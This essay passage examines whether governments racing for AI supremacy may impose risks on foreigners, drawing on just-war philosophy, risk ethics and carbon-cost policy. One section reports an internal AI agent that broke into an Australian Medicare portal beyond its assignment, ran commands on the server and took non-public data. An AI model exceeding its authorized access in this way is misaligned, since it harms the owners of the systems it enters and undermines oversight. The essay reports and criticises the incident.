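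If saving five strangers matters more than not killing the bystander, and saving her daughter matters more than saving five strangers, then saving her daughter matters more than not killing the bystander. So when a single meteor is falling toward her daughter, she may divert it even though doing so will kill the bystander. Lazar illustrates this with made-up weights of 1,000 for not killing the bystander, 1,050 for saving the five and 1,100 for saving the daughter.

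The philosopher Frances Kamm has shown that permissions don't always combine in this way. You may miss an appointment to save a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may hit golf balls instead of taking that risk, but you may not miss the appointment to hit golf balls. Lazar replies that you may skip the rescue because it is dangerous, not because you want to hit golf balls, whereas the daughter's life is at stake in both of his cases. He admits that his argument is less secure if the mother is permitted, but not required, to save her daughter over the five.

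A more damaging objection, from McMahan's *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, is that armies almost always create new dangers, whereas the mother redirects one that already exists. Philippa Foot, who invented the trolley problem, contrasted turning the trolley, which seems permissible, with a case that does not, in which doctors can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill another. Judith Thomson's explanation was that the person who turns the trolley only improves the distribution of a harm that somebody will suffer anyway. McMahan thinks the same distinction applies to the meteor, so that if the mother could stop it only with a bomb whose blast would kill a bystander, she would have to let it fall.

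Lazar argues in *A Reply to McMahan* that some wrongful killings are worse than others, and that some killing in war is no worse than what the mother does. Soldiers, for instance, can defend themselves, and many chose to face danger. This is reasonable for soldiers, but it doesn't explain why creating a threat is no worse than redirecting one. It also doesn't justify killing civilians in a country that isn't fighting, because they are defenseless and never chose to take part.

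A hurried AI project would endanger civilians abroad by creating a threat. If a rival also hurries to build the same system regardless, as the project's defenders might argue, people elsewhere would face two dangerous projects instead of one. The comparison with a meteor already on its way would work only if hurrying at home made the rival's project less dangerous.

### What soldiers may do on a community's behalf

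Lazar extends the argument from a mother's duties to an army's by imagining a village of a hundred families with no government. Raiders attack, each with an innocent captive tied to his horse, so the villagers can't defend themselves without endangering the captives. They fight anyway, each to protect their own family and friends. Later they appoint their best fighters as a militia. Lazar sees no reason why the justification should disappear when the militia fights for them. A bailiff may collect a debt because the creditor has authorized him to, and soldiers may likewise act on their community's duties to the people its members love.

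On this argument, a government takes on its citizens' duties to their families and friends. Most people's families and friends live in the same country as they do, so protecting the country protects them. The argument doesn't assume that strangers owe each other anything as compatriots, so it avoids most of the controversy over what grounds a duty to fellow citizens.

Lazar's argument also justifies much less than a government seeking AI supremacy would need. He applies it to threats to people's most vital interests, such as death, rape and famine. He doubts that parents owe it to their children to protect democratic institutions, so he says his argument can't justify war against an enemy that threatens only institutions or territory. Technological dominance and economic growth are even further from what parents owe their children. And he defends killing only when the numbers killed and saved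 are about equal, which would exclude a policy that saved a thousand citizens by killing ten thousand foreigners.

Lazar also thinks that duties to loved ones can't justify using innocent people as a means. A mother may not kill a stranger for his organs to save her daughter, because she would be benefiting from his presence. She gains nothing from the presence of the bystander under the diverted meteor. Similarly, a government that disabled a hostile army's data center, knowing that a clinic nearby would lose power too, would gain nothing from the patients' suffering. But if it shut down clinics to force the rival government to slow its AI project, it would be using the patients' suffering to apply pressure. A government that let its AI agents practice breaking into foreign hospitals would also be using people.

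McMahan adds that only the closest ties, such as a parent's to a child, could justify killing a bystander, and that being neighbors certainly couldn't. But a soldier hardly ever knows that he has to kill someone to save a person that close to him. Usually he knows at most that by killing he may slightly reduce the risk to that person. An engineer on a national AI project knows even less, since the threat to her children depends on what a foreign government might do with a system it may never finish.

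Lazar's earlier article, *Do Associative Duties Really Not Matter?*, has an example closer to the case of compatriots. Your country is fighting an unjust war, though not an outrageously unjust one, and you are operating an anti-aircraft gun. An enemy pilot is about to bomb a military target, and the bombing will also kill some of your friends, family and compatriots. If the pilot is fully justified, you have the same duty not to harm him as you have toward anyone else, but Lazar thinks it isn't obvious that you must hold your fire. That seems right, but the example includes your friends and family, who may be the main reason it is persuasive. The pilot is also about to kill them, whereas a Bolivian farmer who might die in an AI accident threatens nobody.

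### When shared nationality counts

Thomas Hurka defends national partiality in war by comparing nations to families. In his example, an attacker is about to kill a girl, and her father can stop him only by throwing a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Hurka thinks the father may throw it, though a stranger may not. He infers that a nation at war may give some preference to its own civilians over enemy civilians it would kill as a side effect.

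Critics reply by replacing the daughter with a compatriot. David Lefkowitz denies that anyone may save a compatriot by throwing a grenade that will kill a foreigner. Cécile Fabre imagines a Frenchman who can defend his life in two ways, the first of which will kill a French bystander and the second a German bystander. She thinks he may not choose the second just because the German is a foreigner. Both conclude that if shared nationality doesn't justify partiality between individuals, it can't do so in war.

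Davis accepts the critics' claims about individuals but rejects their conclusion about war, because he thinks shared nationality gives people reasons to favor each other only in certain contexts. These reasons cover many interests, including health, safety and education, but unlike a parent's reasons to favor a child, they don't apply in every situation where compatriots meet. He uses three cases to show when they apply.

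In **Desert Island**, you and dozens of people of many nationalities survive a plane crash in the South Pacific. You have some supplies, but not enough to help everyone. One of the other survivors is a compatriot who was on a separate vacation. Davis thinks you have no special reason to favor this person, because your shared nationality has nothing to do with how you met or what you are doing together. You would have such a reason if the survivor were your brother.

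In **Desert Island Rescue**, a small ship from your country's navy reaches the island. It has room for either you and your compatriots or a random group of other survivors. Davis expects many people to agree that the crew has a reason to take the compatriots, since a navy is an institution citizens share and pay for. He mentions the 2006 evacuation of nearly 15,000 American citizens from Lebanon as a similar real case. If a fishing boat arrived instead, and its crew merely happened to come from your country, they should rescue whoever needed it most.

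In **Terrorist Vacation**, people from one country fill a beach resort, and people from another fill the resort next door. Two terrorist groups each attack one resort because of its guests' nationality. Afterward, the survivors can help only some of the wounded. Davis thinks they now have reason to help their compatriots first, because the attackers made nationality matter by choosing their victims on that basis. They wouldn't have this reason if the terrorists had chosen the resorts on other grounds.

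War resembles the naval rescue and the terrorist attacks in that citizens defend themselves through shared institutions, the enemy often attacks them because of their nationality, and the war may threaten the whole life they have built together. So Davis concludes that nationality can count in war even if it doesn't count when one person throws a grenade.

Davis considers an objection in which Bob's life depends on a medical device. An attacker is about to take it, and you can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill two foreign bystanders. Davis's view seems to imply that you may not throw the grenade if Bob owns the device, but may if a national health service provided it. Davis replies that the public source of Bob's care does make a moral difference. He adds that even if this difference is too slight to determine whether you may kill the bystanders, war is different because it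 threatens the foundations of citizens' shared life. The second reply is much better than the first, because the bystanders' right not to be killed can hardly depend on who paid for Bob's device.

Davis claims only that nationality is relevant in war. He leaves open whether it ever matters enough to justify seriously harming outsiders, and says both sides still need an argument about how much it matters. His examples don't provide that argument, because the people on the island and at the resorts are deciding whom to *help*. Someone could agree with him about all three examples and still think it would be wrong for a navy to sink a foreign lifeboat to make room for its own citizens.

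### A race in which nobody has attacked

A national AI program resembles Davis's navy more than his fishing boat. A government pays for it with taxes and runs it for the public, so officials may reasonably protect their own citizens' hospitals before foreign ones. On Davis's view, shared nationality is relevant to how the government uses its program, even in peacetime.

In other respects an AI race is very different from a war. The terrorists in Davis's example made nationality matter by attacking people because of it. A government that calls technological competition a war is trying to make nationality matter just by declaring it one. If that were enough to give it the moral license of a country under attack, its rival could get the same license in the same way, even though neither had attacked the other.

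The people endangered by an AI race also differ from invading soldiers. An invading soldier threatens someone, so the defender can at least try to argue that the soldier has lost his right not to be attacked. A Chinese engineer doesn't threaten anyone merely by training a better model, and a teacher in Nairobi is even further from doing so. The villagers in Lazar's example endangered innocent captives only when raiders were already among their houses and there was no less harmful way to defend themselves. A government worried about what a rival might do in five years still has time to improve its defenses, negotiate or find allies.

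Defenders of supremacy will answer that waiting for an attack could be fatal, because by then the rival's decisive advantage would make resistance useless. Like the liberal nationalist's argument from self-defense, this answer depends on strong evidence that the rival plans to attack. A village that sees raiders saddling their horses may defend itself before they arrive. But a lead in AI is much weaker evidence of a planned attack, especially since the same systems also design drugs and write software.

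If the rival did attack, for example by using AI to shut down the country's power grid, the comparison with war would be much closer. The government could then disable the computers the attack came from, even if some innocent foreigners lost service as a result. It still couldn't treat people in other countries as acceptable losses merely because they were foreign.

### Why risk is harder to judge

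In nearly all of these examples, someone is certain to die. AI policies more often slightly increase foreigners' risk of death, and it is harder to say when that wrongs them.

Every country imposes some risk on others. Airliners can crash on foreign towns, nuclear plants can leak across borders, and viruses can escape from laboratories. No government asks every foreigner for consent, and if it had to, a single refusal would be enough to close an airport. So people's right not to be put at risk can't always be as strict as their right not to be killed.

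Most people think a drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians she narrowly misses. By the same reasoning, a government that risked a million foreign lives on a reckless experiment would wrong those people even if no one was harmed. Lazar (2013) similarly says that exposing people to an unreasonable risk of wrongful harm is an injury in addition to the harm itself. The difficulty is deciding which risks are unreasonable.

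Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several tests. To see how they differ, suppose country A, with 320 million people, wants to keep its lead over a rival by releasing a powerful AI system after three months of safety testing instead of nine. Skipping the other six months adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would kill one million people, spread evenly over the world's eight billion. About 40,000 of the dead would be A's citizens and 960,000 would be foreigners. Keeping the lead removes a 1-in-10,000 chance that the rival will attack A and kill 500,000 of its people. These numbers are only for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones for any such policy.

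### Expected harm

A policy's expected harm is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Shortening the tests is expected to cause 100 deaths, 96 of them abroad, and prevent 50. The policy therefore causes more expected harm than it prevents, unless the government values a citizen's life at more than two foreign lives.

Expected harm is a useful measure because it counts deaths abroad and gives officials a reason to consider unlikely disasters. But the result depends heavily on estimates that a government in a race will want to make in its own favor. If A's officials put the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000, the expected deaths fall to ten and the policy passes easily. Nobody could check either figure against experience, because accidents this rare leave no record.

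Adding up deaths also ignores the difference between harming and not helping. A would cause the deaths from the accident, whereas the rival would cause the deaths from the attack. Someone who thinks it's wrong for the Dutch engineer to redirect the attack to Izmir should require A to prevent substantially more deaths than it risks causing.

### Fair and reciprocal exposure

Drivers put each other in danger every day, yet few have a complaint, because each imposes about as much risk as she bears and all get to use the roads. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher based a theory of accident law on this idea. He argued that people who suffer from a risk much greater than any they impose in return should receive compensation.

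If A and its rival are both rushing their AI projects, they may impose similar risks on each other. Bolivia has no such project, so Bolivians bear this risk without imposing it on anyone else. Everyone, including Bolivians and A's citizens, imposes other risks on the world, for instance by burning fuel or failing to contain an epidemic. Those common risks don't cancel out an additional danger that only a few countries create.

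Equal exposure isn't enough to make a risk acceptable. Two drunk drivers approaching each other impose equal risks, but both should get off the road. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore proposes a stricter standard, on which a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A could come closer to meeting this standard by giving Bolivia the medicines and cyber defenses that A's AI produced, and by setting aside money to compensate victims of an accident. The standard would be harder to meet if A shortened its tests to gain supremacy, since Bolivians would be running a risk to help another country become too powerful for them to resist.

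### Justifiability to each person

On a view associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Officials applying this view compare individuals' objections one at a time rather than adding them together, so a million mild headaches can't outweigh one person's death.

We can apply this test to each person's chance of dying, before anyone knows who will die. Shorter tests raise each Bolivian's chance by 1 in 80 million. Longer tests would leave each of A's citizens with a 1-in-6.4-million chance of dying in the rival's attack, so a citizen's objection to longer tests is more than twelve times as strong as a Bolivian's objection to shorter ones. Surprisingly, the policy passes, although on average it kills twice as many people as it saves.

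The policy passes only because the accident's victims could be anywhere. If the million deaths were certain to occur in Bolivia, each Bolivian would have a much stronger objection, though no more people would die. It seems wrong that a government could make a dangerous policy acceptable by spreading the danger over more people. Some philosophers avoid this result by considering the objections of the people who would actually die. A Bolivian who died in the accident would have lost as much as a citizen who died in the attack. She could also object that A had killed her, whereas A would only have failed to save the citizen.

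The test is more helpful when the government has a safer alternative. Suppose A could hire twice as many testers and do nine months' work in five without losing its lead. A Bolivian could then reasonably reject a shorter round of testing, however small her chance of dying, because A would be endangering her to save on wages. She could also object if A kept the danger secret and gave Bolivia no chance to prepare. A government that took the test seriously would have to look for such alternatives first, and could cite the low odds of harm only to justify the risk that remained.

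If safer testing would actually make A lose its lead, and with it some protection for its citizens, officials may still reasonably give that loss more weight than a neutral observer would. They have a much weaker case for imposing a risk on foreigners that they could have avoided with little loss to A.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and was assigned to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal early on June 19, Australian time, and found a way to run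 commands on the server without a password. It read program files, created a small test file, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The damage was slight. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive." He compared the portal's security to a fence that wasn't very high, but stressed that nobody had asked the agent to climb it. Officials closed the portal, which researchers had used often, and moved its data to more secure systems.

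Even so, Australia was worse off than if OpenAI had left it alone. It had to investigate an intrusion and close a public service because of a test that an American company was running for its own purposes. OpenAI had done Australia a small harm, rather than just declining to share a benefit with it. The company hadn't intended the harm, but Australians hadn't agreed to the risk.

The delay in telling them is easier to condemn. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company didn't email Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, until September 10, twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, where staff didn't notice it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. If the agent had copied patients'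 records or left itself a way back in, Australians would have spent most of the winter unable to protect themselves.

Australia's government is partly to blame, because its security agencies hadn't detected the intrusion and its officials were slow to pass on the news. But once OpenAI knew what had happened, an early warning would have burdened it very little, so its delay fails even the modest standard of taking precautions that don't burden one's own side. OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company's chief strategy officer repeated the apology in person at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 and said that OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

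The breach is poor evidence that an AI race harms foreigners, because a company without competitors could also let a badly contained agent onto the internet. It also happened during training and evaluation, so more months of the same testing might have produced more such incidents. Whether a test makes foreigners safer depends on how well the company contains the system during the test. A single harmless intrusion is also very little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

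The breach is better evidence about whether a country would find out that an AI project abroad had put its people at risk. Australia is a rich American ally with its own cybersecurity agencies, and it still learned of the breach from the company responsible. A country with fewer experts and less influence in Washington would have even less chance of finding out.

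## How much extra weight citizens can carry when everyone is at risk

A dangerous AI system could kill people in every country. A government that hurries to build one for its citizens' protection is therefore trading their safety against that of nearly everyone else alive. Even if it may favor its citizens, it needs some idea of how much. It could use any of three models:

- **Weighing:** A citizen counts for *w* times as much as a foreigner, where *w* is some number above one. The government adds up everyone's gains and losses with these weights and chooses the policy with the best total.
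- **Constraint:** The government first rejects every policy that puts anyone, citizen or foreigner, at too great a risk. It may then favor its citizens when choosing among the remaining policies.
- **Priority:** Citizens come first without limit, so foreigners' interests can only break ties.

The priority model amounts to giving citizens an infinite weight *w*. A policy that lowered each American's chance of dying by one in a billion would save, on average, a third of one life. Under the priority model, that gain would justify killing a billion foreigners. Hardly anyone believes this, and liberal nationalists such as Miller and Tamir clearly don't. But a government can apply the priority model without meaning to if it leaves foreigners out of its calculations, as the United States has sometimes done with carbon emissions.

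### The break-even weight

Consider a policy that lowers every American's risk of death by *a* and raises everyone else's by *b*. There are about 0.34 billion Americans and 7.9 billion other people, so the policy passes the weighing test only if

*w* × 0.34 × *a* > 7.9 × *b*

This means that *w* has to be more than about 23 times *b*/*a*. The 23 is simply the number of foreigners for each American.

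If *a* is one percentage point and *b* is half a point, the policy on average saves 3.4 million Americans and kills 39.5 million foreigners. It is justified only if an American counts for about 12 times as much as a foreigner. Even a government that gave its citizens ten times the weight of other people would have to reject it.

A weight of 12 is hard to defend by pointing to foreign aid budgets, even though rich countries spend far more on saving a life at home than abroad. Those budgets concern whom to help, but here the government would be causing the foreign deaths, as the Dutch engineer would if she redirected the attack to Izmir. If a death the government causes counts twice as much as one it fails to prevent, the break-even weight doubles to about 23.

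Defenders of an American lead may answer that it would make foreigners safer too. If they are right, *b* is negative and the policy passes however much extra weight citizens get. But Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow whom Reed quotes, thinks that most countries without leading AI models of their own will by default bear all of AI's risks and get very little of its benefit.

### Why the same weight permits more to larger states

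The break-even weight depends heavily on how many citizens a state has:

| State | Citizens | Foreigners per citizen | Weight needed if *a* = 1 point and *b* = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4 billion | about 5 | about 2.4 |
| United States | 0.34 billion | about 23 | about 12 |
| Denmark | 6 million | about 1,370 | about 690 |

If all three governments gave each citizen 10 times the weight of a foreigner, China could justify raising every foreigner's risk by two percentage points to lower its own citizens' risk by one. The United States could justify raising it by 0.43 points, and Denmark by less than 0.01 points.

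A defender of the weighing model can reply that this difference is justified. All three governments accept the same ratio of ten foreign deaths for each citizen saved. China may impose more risk on foreigners because one percentage point of risk means 14 million expected deaths among its citizens, compared with 60,000 among Denmark's. That is a fair answer if only totals matter. A Kenyan may still wonder why she has to bear about 280 times as much danger for China's sake as for Denmark's, when each Chinese citizen gains exactly what each Dane would.

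The result looks stranger when borders change. Imagine a policy that makes all 450 million people in the European Union one point safer and everyone else less safe. A French government that gave only French citizens a weight of 10 could accept a rise in risk of up to about 0.14 points for people outside the union. If the member states merged into one country, a government that gave all its citizens the same weight of 10 could accept up to about 0.58 points. The policy would help and endanger the same people as before, but the limit on the added risk to a Kenyan would be about four times as high because the other Europeans had become fellow citizens of the French.

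Adjusting the weights for population would still leave states unequal. For Denmark to be allowed to impose as much risk on each foreigner as the United States, Danish policy would have to give a Dane about 59 times the weight that American policy gives an American. Under the weighing model, states can be equal in the number of foreign lives they may trade for a citizen's life or in the danger they may impose on each foreigner, but not in both.

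### Whether to add up lives

The trouble comes from adding up losses across people. A government could avoid it by comparing people one at a time, as the view associated with Scanlon recommends. An American who would lose one point of safety would then have a stronger objection than a Kenyan who would lose half a point, and the answer would be the same for China, the United States and Denmark, whatever their populations. But this method is too permissive, as it was with the shortened safety tests. It allows the policy even if a citizen counts for no more than a foreigner, although America's version kills nearly twelve times as many people as it saves.

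Unlimited addition has results that are just as bad. A policy that lowered each Chinese citizen's risk of death by one in 10,000 would save about 140,000 people. If each citizen counts ten times as much as a foreigner, those people count for as much as 1.4 million foreigners, slightly more than the population of Estonia. Unlimited addition would therefore permit China to kill everyone in Estonia to spare each Chinese citizen a danger that most of them would never notice.

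So the number of people affected has to count, but there also has to be a limit on what a government may do to anyone for the sake of a better total. A lower *w* would make the Estonian case rarer but wouldn't rule it out, because even a government that gave everyone equal weight would approve if it could save enough people.

### A price for damage abroad

The United States has had to decide, in dollars, how much weight to give harm to foreigners, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage around the world wherever it is emitted. Agencies use the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the long-term damage from emitting one more ton, to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. The estimate depends on whose losses they include.

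*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, traces how the federal estimate of damage from carbon emissions changed. After a federal court faulted an agency in 2008 for putting no value on carbon, the Obama administration formed a working group to produce a common estimate. The group counted damage worldwide, on the grounds that American emissions hurt people everywhere and that the United States couldn't solve the problem alone. President Trump disbanded the group in 2017, and the Environmental Protection Agency then counted only damage to the United States. The estimate for a ton emitted in 2020 fell from $50 to $7, in 2018 dollars. Both estimates use a 3 percent discount rate, the rate at which economists reduce the value of future damage.

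A rule that costs Americans $20 for each ton it prevents passes at the global figure of $50 but fails at the domestic figure of $7. Per ton, Americans lose $13 on balance and foreigners gain $43, so on the weighing model the rule passes as long as Americans count for less than about 3.3 times as much as foreigners. It fails at the domestic figure because that figure gives foreigners no weight. A moderate nationalist would therefore want a figure between the two, but neither administration used one.

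The Biden administration went back to counting global damage in the social cost of carbon. It started with $51 a ton, and E&E News' *EPA floats sharply increased social cost of carbon* reported that the EPA had proposed raising this to $190. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the EPA's final estimates as $190 for a ton emitted in 2020 and $230 for one emitted in 2030, with a 2 percent discount rate. The increase came from newer models and the lower discount rate, as the $51 figure had already counted damage to foreigners in full.

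In May 2025 the second Trump administration dropped the common estimate. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law requires, and to look only at domestic effects unless they have to do otherwise. Quoting Trump's order, he said this was to "prioritize the interests of the American people". He also told agencies not to put a dollar value on the damage, even when a court makes them measure emissions, because he considered the uncertainties too great. He included among these uncertainties whether human emissions are changing the climate at all.

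The administration has since applied this approach to two large decisions. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tons of emissions by 2055 but, unlike in its 2024 analyses, put no value on the climate damage. If each ton did the damage that GAO reports for 2030 emissions, the total would be roughly $500 billion at the old global estimate of $60 a ton, or $66 billion at the domestic estimate of $8. The EPA's own scenarios for the repeal ranged from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion, so the choice of estimate could have changed the result in some of them. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* notes that the agency also repealed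 the standards for power plants in September. State governments can still use the global figure, and Resources for the Future's *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* is a guide for those that want to.

The 2026 policy leaves out harm to Americans too, so it is not a clean example of putting citizens first. A government that gave Americans infinite weight would have looked hard at that harm. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues 2025, revised October 2026), by EPA economists writing in their own names, estimates that a ton emitted in 2030 does $10 to $65 of damage to the US economy. Adding deaths from temperature changes and wildfire smoke raises the range to $46 to $99. Part of the difference from the old $8 comes from a lower discount rate. The repeals would also harm Americans through air pollution. Resources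 for the Future estimates that, together with a further repeal the EPA has proposed, they would cause 95,000 premature deaths from that pollution between 2032 and 2050, mostly in the Midwest and East.

Kopits and colleagues also point out that damage abroad reaches Americans through supply chains, foreign investments and threats to national security, though they say more research is needed to determine how much. So even a government that cared only about its citizens would have reason to count some foreign losses.

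The global figure isn't quite impartial either. As the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* explains, the Biden administration's version adds up what each person would pay to avoid the damage. Rich people can pay more, so their losses count for more. The AI calculations above avoid this problem by counting deaths equally.

The article, by an economist who worked on the Biden estimate, adds that the models behind the social cost of carbon can produce almost any number if someone replaces one reasonable assumption with another. It doesn't follow that the damage is small. Nobody can calculate exactly what a nuclear war would cost, the article notes, yet governments still try to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Estimates of *a* and *b* for an AI project would be at least as shaky.

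### Ruling out catastrophe before favoring citizens

In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, a RAND paper on American AI strategy, Cibralic (2026) argues that leaders have agent-relative obligations to protect their own citizens, but that transformative AI also gives them agent-neutral obligations to prevent grave harm to anyone, whatever their nationality. Cibralic follows Nagel in thinking that both make legitimate demands and that reasoning cannot remove the tension between them. Cibralic proposes a limit rather than a single balance: catastrophic and irreversible risk should restrict which strategies are permissible at all, and leaders may make trade-offs in favor of citizens only within that limit.

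Suppose the US government has three options. A sprint lowers each American's risk of death by 1 percentage point and raises each foreigner's by 0.5. A careful lead lowers Americans' risk by 0.6 points and raises foreigners' by 0.02. A joint program with other countries lowers Americans' risk by 0.5 points and leaves foreigners' unchanged. On the weighing model, a government that gave its citizens a weight of 30 would choose the sprint.

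A rule that no policy may raise anyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by more than 0.1 points would exclude the sprint, however much the government cares about Americans. Compared with the joint program, the careful lead would save another 340,000 Americans and kill about 1.6 million foreigners. A government that gives Americans five times the weight of foreigners would choose the careful lead, and one that gives them four times the weight would choose the joint program. Partiality can therefore still affect which of the permitted policies a government chooses. People who think that even the careful lead kills too many foreigners can set a lower limit, or hold that ordinary duties not to harm still apply below it.

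The emphasis on irreversible harm makes sense because governments make mistakes. Washington can repeal an export rule that turns out to be unfair to Indonesia and pay compensation, but nobody can put it right if an AI system kills a tenth of humanity, and most of the dead will have had no say in the decision. The constraint also works with less precise estimates. Officials don't need to know whether the sprint's risk to foreigners is 0.5 points or 0.8, as long as they can tell that it is well above the limit of 0.1. If the risk were close to 0.1, they would still be uncertain whether the sprint exceeded the limit.

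Choosing the limit is harder than explaining why there should be one. It can't be zero, since nobody can prove that a new AI system has no chance of causing a disaster. One reasonable test is whether Americans would accept the same danger from a Chinese project that made Chinese citizens safer. The limit would also have to apply to all governments' projects combined. Otherwise, ten countries could each keep to the limit with a project that added 0.1 points of risk, and a Bolivian farmer would face an extra point.

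### Rivals who ignore the limit

The obvious objection is that a rival may not accept such a constraint. If the United States gives up the sprint and China doesn't, foreigners may face the same catastrophe anyway, and Americans may face it without the protection of a lead.

The force of this point depends on what the constraint is for. If it limits what a government may do to people, China's recklessness doesn't permit Washington to endanger Kenyans, who have broken no rule. But Cibralic speaks of obligations to *prevent* grave harms, and a government serious about prevention has to consider what its rival will do. Suppose China's project would add 2 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, and an American sprint would stop that project while adding only 0.5 points. A strict ban on the sprint would then leave everyone in more danger.

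In this case the Kenyan would also have good reason to want the American sprint, because it would make her safer. The argument for it is therefore impartial and doesn't require giving Americans extra weight. But to use this argument, Washington has to show that its sprint would replace the Chinese project. If both projects went ahead, her risk would be about 2.5 points. When two countries each cite the other as their reason for ignoring the limit, both projects are more likely to go ahead than one is to replace the other.

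A government that keeps to the limit can still defend itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, whatever course the technology takes. The United States would make AI systems and the institutions around them more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Much of this would be worth doing even if China ignored every limit, and most of it puts no Kenyan at risk. However, it might not be enough against a rival with a decisive lead.

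### When every option is dangerous

The constraint faces a harder problem if no option is safe enough. Sprinting could cause an accident, holding back could let a reckless rival dominate, and a treaty could collapse after one side secretly broke it. If each option carried more than 0.1 points of catastrophic risk, the constraint would forbid them all, even though the government has to choose one.

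The limit could instead be relative, excluding any policy much more dangerous than the safest one available. If the sprint carried a 3-point risk of global catastrophe, the careful lead 1.2 points and the joint program 1 point, the government would have to drop the sprint but could still consider the other two. It would have to decide whether a difference of 0.2 points was "much", and its preference for its own citizens could easily influence the answer. Among 7.9 billion foreigners, 0.2 points means nearly 16 million more deaths on average. That is far too many to treat the two policies as equally safe, so with stakes this high the margin would have to be very small.

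A relative limit is also easier to abuse. An official who wants to sprint only has to say that the alternatives are just as dangerous. Aschenbrenner's dismissal of a safety treaty as fanciful shows how quickly someone can rule out an alternative. The government should therefore have to give evidence about the options it rejects as well as the one it prefers. It can't know how dangerous a joint program would be if it has never tried to negotiate one.

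## Whether protecting citizens requires security or supremacy

A government that wants to race to AI supremacy will usually say it has no choice. That claim combines premise 2, that a rival's decisive lead in AI would gravely threaten the government's citizens, with premise 3, that only supremacy protects them adequately. Both premises could be false even if the government is right about what it owes its citizens.

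### What a duty to protect demands

A duty to protect people is a duty to guard them against grave threats using the least harmful means that are adequate. A singer's bodyguard has to check the doors and watch the crowd. She doesn't have to make the singer the most powerful person in the city, and she may not lock the other guests at the singer's hotel in their rooms, even if that would make the singer slightly safer.

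Grave threats include conquest, mass death and a long failure of the power grid. No policy removes all danger, so protection is adequate when it reduces a danger to the level the government accepts for comparable dangers. Americans have lived for decades within range of Russian missiles that no American defense could reliably stop, and hardly anyone thinks every president in that time neglected a duty to protect them. If two policies both protect citizens adequately, the government must choose the one that does less harm to everyone else.

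Good defenses do less harm than supremacy, but they may protect citizens slightly less well. Suppose defenses would cut the chance of a devastating attack to 1 in 1,000 and supremacy would cut it to 1 in 1,200. Supremacy isn't necessary just because it alone provides that extra safety. Someone who can walk away from a drunk at a small risk of being punched isn't justified in shooting him to remove the risk. The extra safety has to be large enough to justify the extra harm, as it might be if good defenses left the chance of an attack at 1 in 10.

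Citizens' security depends on what others can and would do to them. Two countries can both be secure in this sense, even though only one can be superior to the other.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less secure. Country A builds up its AI to deter an attack. Country B sees what A could now do but can't be sure what A intends, so it builds up its own AI, and A takes this as proof that B was already a threat. Even if neither intended to attack, both may end up less safe.

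The dilemma is milder when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones, but with AI they often can't. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear programs need facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI often work the same way. Checking a rival's AI would therefore mean prying into the rival's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognizable, for instance by running them on distinct hardware.

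Even defensive systems can alarm a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the superpowers signed a treaty in 1972 to limit missile defenses because they feared such defenses would upset the balance that kept either side from striking first.

Supremacy is the extreme case, because it would make the security of B's citizens depend on A's goodwill. A's current leaders might sincerely promise to leave B's citizens alone, but they can't make that promise for their successors.

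Even a mistaken fear can lead to an attack. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. In exercises about the arrival of AGI described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025), participants who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. So a government that believes premise 3 may become more dangerous to other countries even if the premise is false.

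Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks rivals are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. If she is right, both sides have reason to move quickly and openly, but neither has a reason to seek supremacy.

### How a small lead could become decisive

The best case for premise 3 starts with AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade's worth would take a year. They call this "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI assists people.

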